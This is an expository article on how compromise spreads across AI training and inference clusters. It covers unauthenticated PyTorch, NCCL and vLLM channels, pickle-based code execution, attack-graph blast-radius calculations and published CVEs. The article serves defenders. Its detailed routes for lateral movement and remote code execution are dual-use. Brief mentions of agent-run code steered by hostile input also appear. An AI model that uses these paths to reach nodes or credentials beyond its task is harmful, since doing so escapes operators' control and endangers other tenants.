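# Trust between nodes and the spread of compromise in distributed AI systems

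## The parts of a training or inference cluster and what they trust

Large AI models run on clusters, which are groups of networked machines that work together on one job. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node. A node spends much of its time acting on messages from other nodes, such as instructions to start a program, add a set of numbers to its own, or load a file. An intruder who breaks into one node can send such messages too. Whether the intruder can then control the rest of the cluster depends mostly on what the other nodes accept as proof of who sent a message.

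In some clusters, machines accept anything that arrives over the internal network, so a break-in on one node is close to a break-in on all of them. In others, each machine has to present its own credential (a key, token, password or certificate used to prove identity) and can connect only to the few machines it needs, so an intruder may get no further than the first node. A single cluster often mixes the two approaches.

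### Why one model needs many machines

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Training also stores optimizer state, a running record used to calculate each adjustment, and activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. For the largest models, all of this far exceeds the memory of one GPU, as Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*. They ran an internal NVIDIA model with two trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. At two bytes each, its parameters alone would take up four terabytes.

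Engineers divide the work in three main ways. In data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training data. After each step, the copies average their gradients (the corrections each computed from its share) so they stay identical. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, stores only a slice of the parameters on each GPU and gathers the rest shortly before the GPU needs them.

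Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrix multiplications across several GPUs, which must combine their partial results in every layer. This creates a lot of traffic between the GPUs, and each group is commonly kept inside one machine, according to *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026).

Pipeline parallelism gives consecutive blocks of layers, called stages, to different GPUs. Each stage passes its activations to the next and, in training, gets gradients back.

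Large jobs often combine all three. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) has an example with 32 GPUs: two copies of the model, each cut into four stages, with four GPUs sharing the layers of each stage. Usually one process drives each GPU, and the software gives each process a number and calls it a rank. A collective operation is a step in which the ranks combine or exchange data, such as averaging gradients. The job cannot continue until the ranks have received their partners' data, so the designers of this software had good reason to make the exchange fast and little reason to add checks that would slow it.

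The division of work also affects how much of the model an intruder finds on one node. A node may hold the whole model under plain data parallelism, but only the layers of one stage under pipeline parallelism. Under fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a small slice but receives the other slices during every pass, so an intruder who can read its memory could in principle collect the whole model over time.

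### A training job from submission to checkpoint

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on four nodes with eight GPUs each. The cluster runs Slurm, SchedMD's open-source scheduler for Linux clusters.

The researcher first logs in to a login node, a shared machine for preparing and submitting work. The login node typically requires an individual credential (a password or a personal key). Authentication is checking who is making a request, and authorization is deciding what that party may do.

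The submission goes to the scheduler's controller, which picks the nodes. The controller is part of the control plane, the services that decide what runs where and can give orders to nodes. According to Timon Vogt's slides for a course on administering such systems, the controller receives an encrypted, tamper-proof object containing the user and group number of the sending process, rather than the researcher's password. The controller accepts those numbers because the sending machine had the cluster's cryptographic key, which every host must have, according to SchedMD's *Authentication Plugins* page. The key is therefore a shared secret, a credential that many parties hold, and whoever has it can pose as any of them. Authorization comes next, and administrators can restrict each queue to certain users, running times and job sizes.

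Every compute node runs a background program that SchedMD's *Overview* of Slurm compares to a remote shell, because it waits for work, executes it, returns the status and waits for more. The program runs as root, the account with full rights over a machine, because it has to start and manage all users' jobs.

The node has to check authentication and authorization separately when it receives an order to start a step of the job, because the order comes from the researcher's own launch command rather than from the controller. The node can use the cluster key to verify who sent the order, but not whether the controller has assigned it that work. It therefore also checks a second credential, signed by the controller, that authorizes this step on these particular nodes.

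Before the program can start, the node has to get the software, often as a container image (a packaged file system with the program and its libraries) from an image registry, or as separate packages from a package index. The registry normally presents a certificate, which proves which server answered but not who built the image. If the job requests the image by a name that people can reassign, the node will run whatever image the last person with write access assigned to that name. The *Security Policy* of PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, states that its developers made the image tags in their build system's registry immutable so that a malicious contribution cannot alter earlier images.

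When the 32 ranks start, they have to find one another. One serves as the meeting point, and the others connect to its network address. For collective operations they would typically use NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) explains that each process joins the group by presenting an identifier that all of them share. This identifier brings the right processes together but does not prove which process is presenting it, and PyTorch's own distributed features do not authenticate peers at all. The ranks of an ordinary training job therefore depend on a trusted network, which is one where receivers accept a message because of where it comes from, without further proof.

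Most of the data then moves over the high-speed fabric, with NVLink connecting nearby GPUs and InfiniBand or a similar network connecting machines. NCCL does not encrypt network traffic by default, according to NVIDIA's *Setup* page for the library. Developers can now give all processes of a job a common key, which NCCL uses to authenticate its ordinary TCP connections but not InfiniBand or NVLink traffic. On those links, NCCL itself requires no proof of a rank's identity beyond its place on the fabric.

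The ranks periodically save the parameters and optimizer state to shared storage as a checkpoint, from which the job can resume. Many network file systems accept whatever user number the client machine reports, so in effect they trust every machine that can connect. Another job may load the checkpoint months later with no evidence of its origin except the directory it is in. PyTorch's developers warn that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, and they advise against loading any untrusted checkpoint unless the loader is set to accept only weights. Without that setting, anyone who could write to the directory may be able to run code on every node that loads the file.

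### A request to a model server

Serving a finished model involves fewer parties, but the model may still be too large for one machine. In that case, the *Parallelism and Scaling* guide for vLLM, an open-source model server, recommends tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism across nodes. With two nodes of eight GPUs each, as in the guide's example, each node holds about half of the layers and splits every layer across its eight GPUs.

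A client sends a prompt to the server over HTTP. The server requires an API key only if the operators have set one, and Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* page lists the default as none. A single key for the whole server shows that the caller knows the key but doesn't identify the caller. vLLM's *Security* page also lists several addresses on the server that work without the key, some for running the model and others for controlling the server.

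The callers may be several teams or customers. Each is a tenant, a party that shares infrastructure with others but should be kept apart from them. vLLM does not isolate tenants on the same server process, since it schedules their requests together and lets them share caches. Its developers advise operators who need isolation to run a separate instance for each tenant.

The front process sends the request to the ranks on both nodes. The first node runs its layers and sends the activations to the second, which runs the remaining layers and produces the next piece of text. This repeats until the answer is complete. With suitable network adapters, the activations pass directly between GPU memory and the network, bypassing the CPU. The second node has no proof that the activations it receives came from the first. vLLM's developers describe all communication between nodes as insecure by default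 and tell operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. A process on the internal network therefore needs no key to send data to the ranks, even if clients outside the cluster need one to submit a request.

Credentials spread along the same path. vLLM can distribute its ranks with Ray, a framework for running programs across machines whose developers expect a safe network and trusted code. When it does, it copies the front process's environment variables to the workers, except for a short list and any others the operators exclude. These variables can include keys to cloud storage or a token for Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, so a credential meant for one process can end up on every node.

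A request can also start new programs. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, and it runs on the cluster as one more workload, meaning any program or job that runs on one or more nodes. vLLM offers a demonstration tool, off by default, that runs model-written code in a container. The container has no network isolation unless the operators add it, and it may be able to reach internal services. A rank that accepts connections from anywhere will also accept them from this container.

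Neither the training job nor the request involves attestation by default. Attestation is a signed statement, rooted in hardware, of what hardware and software a machine is running. Without it, the cluster accepts a node that has the right key or address even if somebody has replaced the node's software.

### The threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker already has. The one used here assumes that the attacker can already run code on one node. They may have got in through a stolen login, a tampered package, a malicious checkpoint, or code that a model wrote after reading hostile input. The route matters less than which identities the attacker can now use from that node and which systems they can reach and change.

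This starting point weakens some standard advice. The developers of PyTorch, vLLM and Ray all tell operators to rely on an isolated network. That is sensible against an outsider, but an intruder on a node is already inside the network. According to OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration*, vLLM's developers even left a serious flaw in an older engine unfixed and recommended a secure network instead, because the engine was already off by default and the repair would have been invasive. PyTorch's developers warn that anyone who can reach the network used by its distributed features can run any code with the rights of the user who started the PyTorch program, so being able to reach a rank is nearly the same as controlling it.

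An intruder's rights on a node determine which credentials they can use. With an ordinary user's rights, the intruder can use that user's tokens and, if the node can submit jobs, submit them in that user's name. With root, the intruder can also use the cluster key. SchedMD warns in its *Quick Start Administrator Guide* that users with root on a machine set up to submit jobs could read the security keys and run jobs as root on the cluster. Compute nodes hold the same key, so the warning plausibly applies to them too.

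A compromised rank can do some damage without a false identity because it is already a legitimate member of its job. It can send false gradients or activations, which its partners will combine with their own, and it can overwrite any checkpoint that its user has permission to change.

Lateral movement is an intruder's progress from one compromised node or account to others. The blast radius is the set of nodes, data and credentials that the intruder can reach from a given starting point. (Engineers who study hardware faults use the phrase differently. In *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) it refers to how far the failure of a GPU disrupts a training job.)

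In the researcher's 32-GPU job with default settings, an intruder with ordinary user rights on one node can probably act as the same user on the other three nodes and reach that user's tokens and files on shared storage. An intruder with root rights may be able to reach every node that Slurm manages, including those running other tenants' jobs. If each node held a key valid only for itself, root on one node would not let the intruder impersonate the others.

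## How access spreads from one node to others

A real cluster may have thousands of machines and accounts, too many for engineers to trace an intruder's possible steps one by one. They can instead draw the system as an access graph, which security researchers usually call an attack graph. Its vertices, or points, are nodes, accounts and credentials. An edge from A to B means that whoever controls A can also take control of B. Lateral movement is a path along these edges, and a node's blast radius is everything that can be reached from it.

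The edges have a direction. An administrator's account gives control of every machine on which it has administrative rights, but controlling one of those machines gives access to the account only if the administrator has left something there that allows it. One machine may need several vertices, one for root and one for each user account. The graph has an edge from root to each user account, and an edge in the opposite direction only where some setting or known flaw lets an ordinary user become root.

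### The kinds of edge

A service that obeys any caller has an incoming edge from every machine that can connect to it. PyTorch's distributed features are one example. Others occur in applications that run on Kubernetes, the most widely used open-source software for running containers on many machines. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and by default every pod can connect to every other. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source applications for Kubernetes and found 634 network misconfigurations. The researchers assumed an attacker with one container, access to the cluster network and no other privilege. In Concourse, a tool that builds and tests software automatically, the main server had a command channel to each of its workers that only it should have been able to use, but these channels were open to the whole cluster network. From an ordinary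 pod, the researchers could start containers of their choice on the workers and edit running jobs.

A stored credential needs its own vertex in the graph, with an edge from each node that stores it and an edge to each system that accepts it. If 64 nodes all store and accept the same secret, its vertex has 64 edges in and 64 out, and an engineer can see at once which key connects them. Leaving the credential out and connecting the nodes directly would take 4,032 edges, one for each ordered pair.

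An intruder who obtains a signing key can assume any identity that key can issue. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, point out that this access need not follow the layout of the network. If machines on separate network segments accept credentials from the same issuer, an intruder who controls the issuer can reach them all. In one of their examples, two services begin to accept credentials from an issuer in another trust domain. The traffic between the domains doesn't change, but an intruder who compromises the issuer can now reach both services.

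An administrator who logs in to a machine creates an edge from the machine to the administrator, a direction that is easy to overlook. The administrator has rights over the machine, but during the session the machine also holds whatever lets it act for the administrator, and an intruder on the machine can use that too.

Shared services such as a scheduler or an image registry have edges to all the nodes that follow their instructions or run their files. An intruder may be able to take over such a service or impersonate it. Bufalino and colleagues found that impersonation was possible in Thanos, an add-on for a monitoring system. Kubernetes uses labels to decide which pods receive a service's requests, and two Thanos components had the same label, so an intruder in either one could receive requests meant for the service. The likely damage was an outage or a larger bill, so this kind of edge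 may give an intruder much less than full control of the nodes it leads to.

An intruder with read access to shared storage can take any credentials in the files. If the intruder has write access, they can change the files to reach every account that later runs or loads them, as with the checkpoints described earlier. This works even if the intruder and the victim have no network connection to each other, because both connect to the same storage.

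### Computing a blast radius

The usual method is breadth-first search, which explores everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on:

1. Make a list of what the intruder controls. At first it holds only the compromised node, with the rights the intruder has there.
2. Follow every edge that leaves a vertex on the list, and add each vertex it leads to.
3. If a new vertex is a credential, look again at the systems that the intruder could connect to but that refused access. Add an edge to each one that accepts this credential.
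4. Repeat until a complete pass adds nothing, then count the nodes on the list, including the starting node.

Step 3 is included because many systems require both a network connection and a credential. A server that refuses the intruder at the start may let them in three steps later, once they have both.

An intruder can spread through a distributed system even when its users do nothing unusual. Suppose the intruder has a researcher's ordinary rights on one compute node. From there, the intruder can reach the other nodes in the job, the researcher's storage directory and a token in the environment variables. A colleague's job loads checkpoints from that directory, which gives the intruder a way into the colleague's account. The colleague maintains the team's container images, so the intruder can then reach the registry and, through it, every node that will fetch those images.

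The search never removes anything from the list. Li (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, notes that many attack-graph models assume attackers keep every privilege they gain, which greatly reduces the number of situations to consider. Under that assumption, the search processes each edge only once, so it is fast even on a graph with millions of edges. The result somewhat overstates the attacker's access, since in practice sessions end and passwords change.

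An engineer can describe a whole cluster with one number by repeating the search from every node and averaging the results. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, define their blast-radius estimate this way, as the expected share of all machines that an intruder would compromise, averaged over starting points. They include the starting machine in that share.

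### Heat-ray and the identity snowball

The most detailed measurement of such a graph is fairly old and comes from an office network. In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), who all worked at Microsoft, studied an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They focused on what they called an identity snowball attack, in which an intruder uses the identities of people logged in to one machine to take over others, then does the same with the people logged in to those.

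The organisation used Kerberos, a widely deployed login system. When a person logs in, Kerberos by design gives the machine a ticket that lets it act for that person elsewhere without asking for the password again. An intruder on the machine can also use the ticket, and if the person has administrative rights on fifty other machines, the intruder can probably take over most of them.

Dunagan and colleagues collected 8.5 days of data in March 2007. Their graph had 351,919 vertices: 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups (lists of accounts that receive rights together). It had about 4.5 million edges of four kinds: an account had logged in to a machine, an account belonged to a group, an account had administrative rights on a machine, or a group had administrative rights on a machine. Only 130,796 of the edges were distinct logins, but without them no edge would lead from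 a machine back to an account, and no snowball could start.

The researchers then picked 1,000 machines at random from those where somebody had logged in during the period. From 981 of them, an intruder could reach more than 1,000 other machines. For confidentiality, the researchers did not publish exact counts above 1,000, which is about half a percent of the machines. Nearly any starting point was therefore enough for a large intrusion, but the published counts don't show whether the intruder could have taken most of the organisation.

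The researchers built the graph without login times, as if every ticket remained available indefinitely. To check how much this mattered, they tested the opposite assumption, that each ticket disappeared immediately after the login, and counted only logins within the 8.5 days. From the median of 100 random starting machines, an intruder could still compromise over 700 machines within a day and over 1,000 within four days, so the snowball evidently did not result from ignoring login times.

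Heat-ray was a program that proposed edges to remove. It looked for a sparse cut, a small set of edges whose removal splits the graph into large separate parts. People need many of these edges for their work, so an administrator marked each proposal as acceptable or not. A machine-learning model used the answers to estimate which other edges people could do without, and the program then made new proposals.

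In a sample of 1,000 starting machines, the number that led to more than 1,000 others fell from 981 to 453 after one round of 78 changes. Dunagan and colleagues attribute the drop to the changes that removed excessive group rights, since some machines had given administrative rights to groups with thousands of members. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, the number was 41. The whole exercise took less than three hours. Most of the later changes stopped powerful accounts from logging in to machines where they had no need to.

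Rules of thumb did much worse. The researchers tried removing rights from the groups that combined the most members with the most machines, and restricting the most powerful accounts to one machine each, but more than 240 of the 1,000 starting machines could still reach over 1,000 others. Whether an edge is dangerous depends on what lies on both sides of it, which a list of large groups or powerful accounts doesn't show.

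The researchers calculated the fall to 41 on the graph. They used guidelines drawn up with the organisation's administrators to decide which changes were acceptable, so a different organisation might have rejected more of the changes. They studied only one organisation, though they give reasons to expect the same problem in others.

### Attack graphs of newer clusters

Datadog's *KubeHound* (2023) applies the same idea to Kubernetes. It reads a cluster's configuration and builds a graph in which each edge is something an attacker could do to improve their position, such as breaking out of a container onto the node that runs it. According to Datadog, it can collect the data for a cluster of 100,000 containers in under five minutes and build the graph in under thirty. In the company's demonstration, an intruder has taken over a job-scheduling container in a fictional cluster of 85 nodes. KubeHound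 finds no path from that container to full control of the cluster, but it finds two ways onto the nodes. It also narrows the investigation from 300 different containers to 14.

Published graphs of AI clusters seem to be rare. *CISAF* (2025) comes closest. It assesses risks to academic and research computing infrastructure by mapping the system's architecture and tracing paths to particular critical assets. A language model generates candidate steps for these paths, and people review them. *CISAF* does not give an average reach to compare with Heat-ray's. For training clusters, small worked examples are therefore a better guide than any survey.

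### A cluster of 64 nodes

A hypothetical cluster of 64 nodes runs eight jobs on eight nodes each. Every node carries out commands from anyone who holds a key it accepts, and stores the key it uses to communicate with its peers.

If all 64 nodes accept the same key, an intruder on any one of them has that key and can reach the rest. Giving each job its own key limits the intruder to the eight nodes of one job, including the node where they started.

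Now suppose an administrator has left a credential on one node that all 64 nodes accept. An intruder who starts on that node can reach every node, and so can one who starts on any of the seven other nodes in the same job, because the job key gives access to the node with the credential. An intruder can therefore reach 64 nodes from each of these eight starting points, but still only eight from each of the other 56. The average reach from a random start is (8 × 64 + 56 × 8) / 64 = 15 nodes.

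If *m* of the eight jobs contain such a node, the average is 8 + 7*m*.

| Arrangement | Starting nodes that lead to all 64 | Average reach |
|---|---|---|
| One key accepted everywhere | 64 | 64 |
| A separate key for each job | 0 | 8 |
| Separate keys, administrator's credential in one job | 8 | 15 |
| Separate keys, administrator's credential in four jobs | 32 | 36 |
| Separate keys, administrator's credential in every job | 64 | 64 |

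In the bottom row, the separate job keys no longer limit the intruder, because eight forgotten credentials, one per job, have the same effect as a single key for the whole cluster. If all eight copies were in the same job, the average would still be 15, so the location of the copies matters more than their number.

The average of 15 nodes can mislead, because an intruder in this cluster reaches either eight nodes or all of them. The middle column is more useful to an operator who could not survive losing the whole cluster.

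Smaller groups help more than the first two rows suggest. If every node had a key valid only for itself, and one node also stored the administrator's credential, only that node would give access to the others. The average reach would be (64 + 63) / 64, or about two.

The bottom row is realistic. Palo Alto Networks' *Kubernetes Privilege Escalation* (2022) reports that 62.5% of the Kubernetes platforms it reviewed placed privileged credentials on every node. In half of the platforms, breaking out of a single container was enough to take over the cluster. The figures come from a company that sells security products, and they are four years old, so some of these platforms may have changed. But the mechanism is part of how people run clusters. Unit 42, the company's research team, explains that Kubernetes can automatically install a helper program on every node, and each copy brings the helper's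 credential (usually a token) with it. If that credential has broad rights, every node holds an administrator's credential.

Other programs can cause the same problem. Yang et al. (2023) found that many third-party applications for Kubernetes receive more permissions than they need, and that an attacker on one worker node can use these to take control of the whole cluster, sometimes by combining the permissions of several applications. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *EPScan*, object that the attacker must first break out of a container onto the node, which they consider difficult in practice. This objection is fair for an intruder confined to a container, but it does not apply to one who already has root on the node. *KubeCap* (2026) adds that the difficulty of escaping depends on the container's settings. Containers often run with capabilities (separate pieces of root's power) that their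 programs do not need, and some of these make escape possible.

### Probability, and why nodes fail together

So far each edge has been either present or absent, but some edges are uncertain. An intruder without keys to the neighbouring nodes may still have some chance of breaking into each one.

A modest risk to each node can make it more likely than not that an intruder will reach at least one other. If an intruder is on one node of an eight-node job, and each of the other seven has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that all seven stay secure is 0.9^7, or about 48%. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore about 52%.

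Tyagi and Murugesan, who work for the security vendor ColorTokens, extend this to whole networks. They give each service a probability that an intruder can use it to move further through the network, higher for remote logins than for database connections. Probabilities along a path multiply, so two steps at 50% give 25%. Alternative paths combine as in the example of the seven peers, so two such paths give 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. They acknowledge that this treats the paths as independent, which may be wrong if an attacker uses a single stolen credential. If both paths depend on the same password, the second may add nothing, leaving the chance at 25%.

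Taipale and Lainio avoid assuming independence by using an upper limit. The chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. For the seven peers, that limit is 70%. The chance also can't be lower than the 10% for a single peer, so the 52% calculated by assuming independence is only one possible value between 10% and 70%.

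Nodes in a training job typically sit near the correlated end of that range, because they run the same container image on the same operating system. Suppose the intruder's chance of 0.1 is really the chance that this shared software has a flaw they can use. Then either all seven peers fall or none do. The chance of losing at least one peer is 10%, which is lower than under independence, but the chance of losing all seven is also 10%, rather than one in ten million. The expected number of lost peers is 0.7 in both cases, so an operator who looks only at the average would not notice the difference.

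Real clusters probably fall between these two cases. If half of each node's 10% risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest from separate causes, the chance that at least one peer is compromised is about 35%, and the chance that all of them are is about 5%.

Shared weaknesses can undermine defences that rely on having several copies. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) gives the usual rule for systems that must keep working during an intrusion: 3*t* + 1 copies can withstand the compromise of *t* of them, so seven copies can withstand two. The rule assumes that the copies have no vulnerability in common. Besides software, *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* lists other things that copies may share, including an encryption key and a single administration, under which one person's mistake can affect every copy.

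Running different software on different nodes reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) notes that programmers who write separate versions of the same program tend to make the same mistakes. In its experiments with ten versions, assuming that flaws were independent led to overestimates of the work an attacker would need, but did not distort two other measures of security. Diversity would also create more work for the operators of a training cluster, who would have to maintain and debug several versions of software that has to work together at every step.

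### Detection, time and unknown flaws

The graph does not distinguish long paths from short ones, but in practice each step takes time and may leave a trace, so a defender has more opportunities to stop a long attack. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) describes intruders who deliberately move slowly and use valid logins to look like ordinary users. *Hopper* (2021) tries to catch them by connecting logins within 24 hours into paths and examining those on which the user's credentials change. An intruder who stays within one researcher's account makes no such change. Ranks that accept messages from anyone produce no login record, so a method based on logins would miss movement inside a training job.

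Unknown flaws are harder to handle because an edge that nobody knows about cannot appear in the graph. Heat-ray left out software flaws, and Taipale and Lainio exclude tampered software and any movement that does not involve credentials. Even the known configuration can be wrong. Bufalino and colleagues describe a configuration file for Apache Flink, a data-processing program, that listed a port the program did not use and omitted one that it did, so a graph drawn from the file would have missed the open port.

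One remedy is to build the graph from observed traffic. *KubeHound* works from the cluster's configuration, while *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) draws its edges from live counts of requests between services. This picks up connections that nobody wrote down, but it misses permitted connections that no program has used yet, which an intruder can use just as well. Combining configuration and traffic data would be safer, because a missing edge usually does more harm than an extra one. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) argues that underestimating the blast radius leads defenders to give low priority to the asset that matters most.

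## Communication libraries that accept any peer on the network

Some edges in an access graph are easy to find because their developers document them. PyTorch's developers, for example, warn that its distributed features accept connections from anywhere. vLLM and many training programs use those features, so the same edge appears in clusters whose operators may never have read the warning.

### How a PyTorch job forms

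Take the earlier training job with 32 ranks on four nodes. Before the ranks can average their gradients, they have to find one another, which PyTorch's developers call rendezvous. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), a reference page that the developers last updated in June 2026, documents the parts of this process. In the default arrangement it goes roughly like this:

1. A launcher starts the 32 processes and gives each one four settings: the address of the node that runs rank 0, a port number on that node, the total number of processes, and the process's own rank.
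2. Rank 0 opens a key-value store called TCPStore on that port, and the other ranks connect to it. The store is a table of named entries, and a connected process can list, read, change and delete them.
3. Each rank writes its own network address in the store and reads the addresses of the others. If the job uses NCCL, rank 0 also puts the group's shared identifier there.
4. The ranks open direct connections to one another. They normally use NCCL for data on GPUs and Gloo, a similar library, for data in ordinary memory.

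None of these steps requires a process to prove its identity. In the documentation's examples, a program that connects to the store supplies an address, a port and a time limit, but no key or password. Each process also supplies its own rank. PyTorch no longer assigns ranks automatically at this point, so it cannot distinguish the real rank 17 from another process that supplies the same number.

The fixed number of processes is a small obstacle to an intruder, who doesn't need a rank to read or change the store. To join a job that expects 32 ranks, the intruder would have to take the place of a real one, which might make the job hang or fail.

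NCCL's optional common key, described earlier, is a partial exception, but it does not protect TCPStore or Gloo. PyTorch currently sets up both NCCL and Gloo when a program names neither, so a GPU job may have Gloo connections that its developers never considered.

vLLM's developers warn that TCPStore listens on all of a node's network interfaces by default. A node often has several, each connecting it to a different network, such as one for administration, one for storage and one for the fast traffic between GPUs. An operator could therefore isolate the GPU network and still leave the store open to every machine on the administration network.

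Developers can avoid TCPStore by using a file on shared storage for the rendezvous between ranks. Only processes that can access the file can then take part, so this step is as safe as the storage system. The direct connections between ranks are unchanged.

### The performance reason

PyTorch's security policy names three components that, for performance reasons, have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted: c10d, the core communication library; RPC, which lets one process call functions in another; and TCPStore. The developers intend them for internal communication only.

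Performance is a better reason to omit encryption than to omit authentication. A large training job exchanges gradients or activations at every step, and encryption adds work for every byte sent, while authentication adds work mainly when two processes connect.

At the largest scale, though, connecting is slow. Red Hat's *PyTorch Distributed is changing and torchcomms is why* (2026) reports that the default start-up of a process group took 14.5 seconds with 8,000 GPUs and 265 seconds with 96,000. Large jobs face this delay repeatedly because they restart after faults and create many groups. PyTorch's developers have benchmarked TCPStore with up to 98,304 ranks, and in version 2.4 they changed its default server software to make it faster.

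As a rough estimate of the delay authentication might add, suppose rank 0 needs one millisecond to check each process that connects to the store. With 32 ranks, the checks take about 0.03 seconds in total, too little to notice. With 96,000 ranks, they take 96 seconds if rank 0 does them one at a time, or six seconds if it does sixteen at a time.

Direct connections are harder, because their number grows with the square of the number of ranks. If every rank connects to every other, 32 ranks need 496 connections and 96,000 ranks need about 4.6 billion. Opening them all would be impractical for a job of that size, and PyTorch already has a setting that makes Gloo open connections only when needed. The performance argument is therefore reasonable for a few enormous jobs, but weak for the much more common job with a few dozen ranks, which uses the same library and defaults.

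### How a message becomes a program

When a process accepts messages from strangers, how much control they gain over it depends on what it does with those messages. If it expects a block of numbers and treats whatever arrives as numbers, a stranger can corrupt its results but can't make it run new code.

RPC is designed to run functions on other machines, so anyone who can use it can run functions on them.

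Other parts of these systems allow the same thing less obviously, through Python's pickle format. To send an object such as a list of settings, a program serializes it into a sequence of bytes, and the receiver deserializes the bytes to rebuild the object. A simple format such as JSON can only describe plain data, such as numbers, text and lists. Pickle can handle almost any Python object, and some objects can only be rebuilt by calling a function. A pickle is therefore a series of instructions, which can include calling a function chosen by the sender.

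Python carries out the instructions while it reads the message, so the sender's function has already run by the time a program can check the finished object for anything suspicious. The function runs with all the rights of the receiving process. For a training job, these normally include access to the user's files, the tokens in the environment variables and the GPU memory.

Ranks can exchange ordinary gradients without pickle because they agree beforehand on the size and type of the data, and NCCL or Gloo transfers the numbers. But PyTorch also has operations that send arbitrary Python objects between ranks, and these use pickle automatically. PyTorch's developers warn that malicious pickle data can run any code and that programs should use these operations only with data they trust.

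That warning is difficult to follow inside a job. One operation broadcasts objects from a single rank to every other rank in its group, and each receiver unpickles them. An intruder who controls the broadcasting rank can therefore run code on all the others, even if every rank has authenticated correctly. In the access graph, this adds an edge from the broadcasting rank to each member of the group.

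### Three flaws in vLLM

Multi-node vLLM has the same basic trust model as PyTorch. It passes activations between ranks and can also transfer its KV cache from one node to another. The KV cache holds intermediate results of the model's attention calculation for text it has already processed, so the model does not have to recompute them for every new word. Some operators process prompts on one group of nodes and generate answers on another, so the second group needs the cache from the first.

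In 2025, vLLM's developers published several advisories about communication between nodes. Three of them show different ways the assumption of a private network can fail. Each has a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known software flaws.

CVE-2025-47277 affected one of vLLM's methods of transferring the KV cache, which sent GPU data through NCCL and control messages separately as Python objects. Operators could give vLLM a private address for this traffic, and the developers intended the service to be reachable only there. *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, reports that PyTorch's TCPStore listened on every interface regardless. PyTorch used the configured address only to connect to the store, not to choose where to listen. An operator who had followed the instructions could still have had a service open to strangers,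 who might have been able to run code on the node.

The flaw affected vLLM versions 0.6.5 to 0.8.4, and only when they used this transfer method with the older V0 engine. In version 0.8.5 the developers added a workaround that forces the store to listen only on the private interface, as operators thought it already did. The store still doesn't require credentials, so an intruder on a node inside the private network can connect to it just as before.

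CVE-2025-30202 also involved a service listening on every interface, but the risk lay mainly in what the service sent out. When vLLM runs across several machines, a primary host sends instructions to the secondary hosts through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), any client that could reach the primary's socket (the endpoint for these connections) received the same broadcasts as the secondary hosts. A client could also slow or block the primary by connecting many times without reading the data. The developers fixed this in vLLM 0.8.5 too.

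People disagreed about how much a listener could learn. vLLM's developers considered the broadcasts useless to an attacker. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-30202* warns that a listener could see users' queries, and rates the loss of confidentiality as high, which gives a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) reaches the same score by rating the possible disruption as high and the loss of confidentiality as none. The developers' account seems more convincing, because they traced the code and found that ZeroMQ carried only descriptions of the data, such as its structure, while the data itself went through PyTorch.

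CVE-2025-30165 involves the same link between primary and secondary hosts, but it endangers the secondary hosts. Each one connects to the primary and unpickles whatever it receives. The secondary hosts don't open a port for this, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections to them doesn't prevent an attack. An intruder who takes over the primary can run code on all of them, so OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026) describes the flaw as an escalation point.

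With eight hosts, an intruder who starts on the primary reaches all eight. An intruder who starts on one of the seven secondary hosts gets no further through this flaw alone, so the average reach is (8 + 7) / 8, or about two. That average understates the risk. The primary usually handles requests from users, which makes it a likely place to start. The secondary hosts also don't check who the primary is, so someone who can redirect traffic on the local network could pose as it. If an intruder can do this from any secondary host, they reach all seven secondary hosts, and the average rises to (8 + 7 × 7) / 8, or about seven.

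vLLM's developers left this flaw, mentioned earlier, unfixed in the V0 engine. GitLab's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) dates the advisory to 6 May 2025. The newer V1 engine did not have the flaw, and the developers expected few people to use the affected arrangement, in which several machines share the work on every layer.

The maintainers sensibly chose not to spend time on an engine that was being phased out. But the secure network they recommended does not protect against a compromised primary, a case the advisory mentions. Operators who depended on V0 needed to move to V1, which would still have left PyTorch's own open connections between the hosts, and removing pickle from one channel removes an edge only if no other channel provides the same edge.

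OSV's record now lists 0.10.0 as the version that fixes the flaw, but its text still includes the decision not to fix it. An operator who reads only the version number may miss the earlier advice to change engine.

### ShadowMQ

The use of pickle over ZeroMQ turned out to be common. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the security company Oligo described the same weakness in model servers from several organisations. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, the company's researchers first noticed it in 2024 in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for building applications with Meta's models. ZeroMQ's Python library has a function that receives a message and unpickles it in one step, and Llama Stack used it on sockets that required no authentication.

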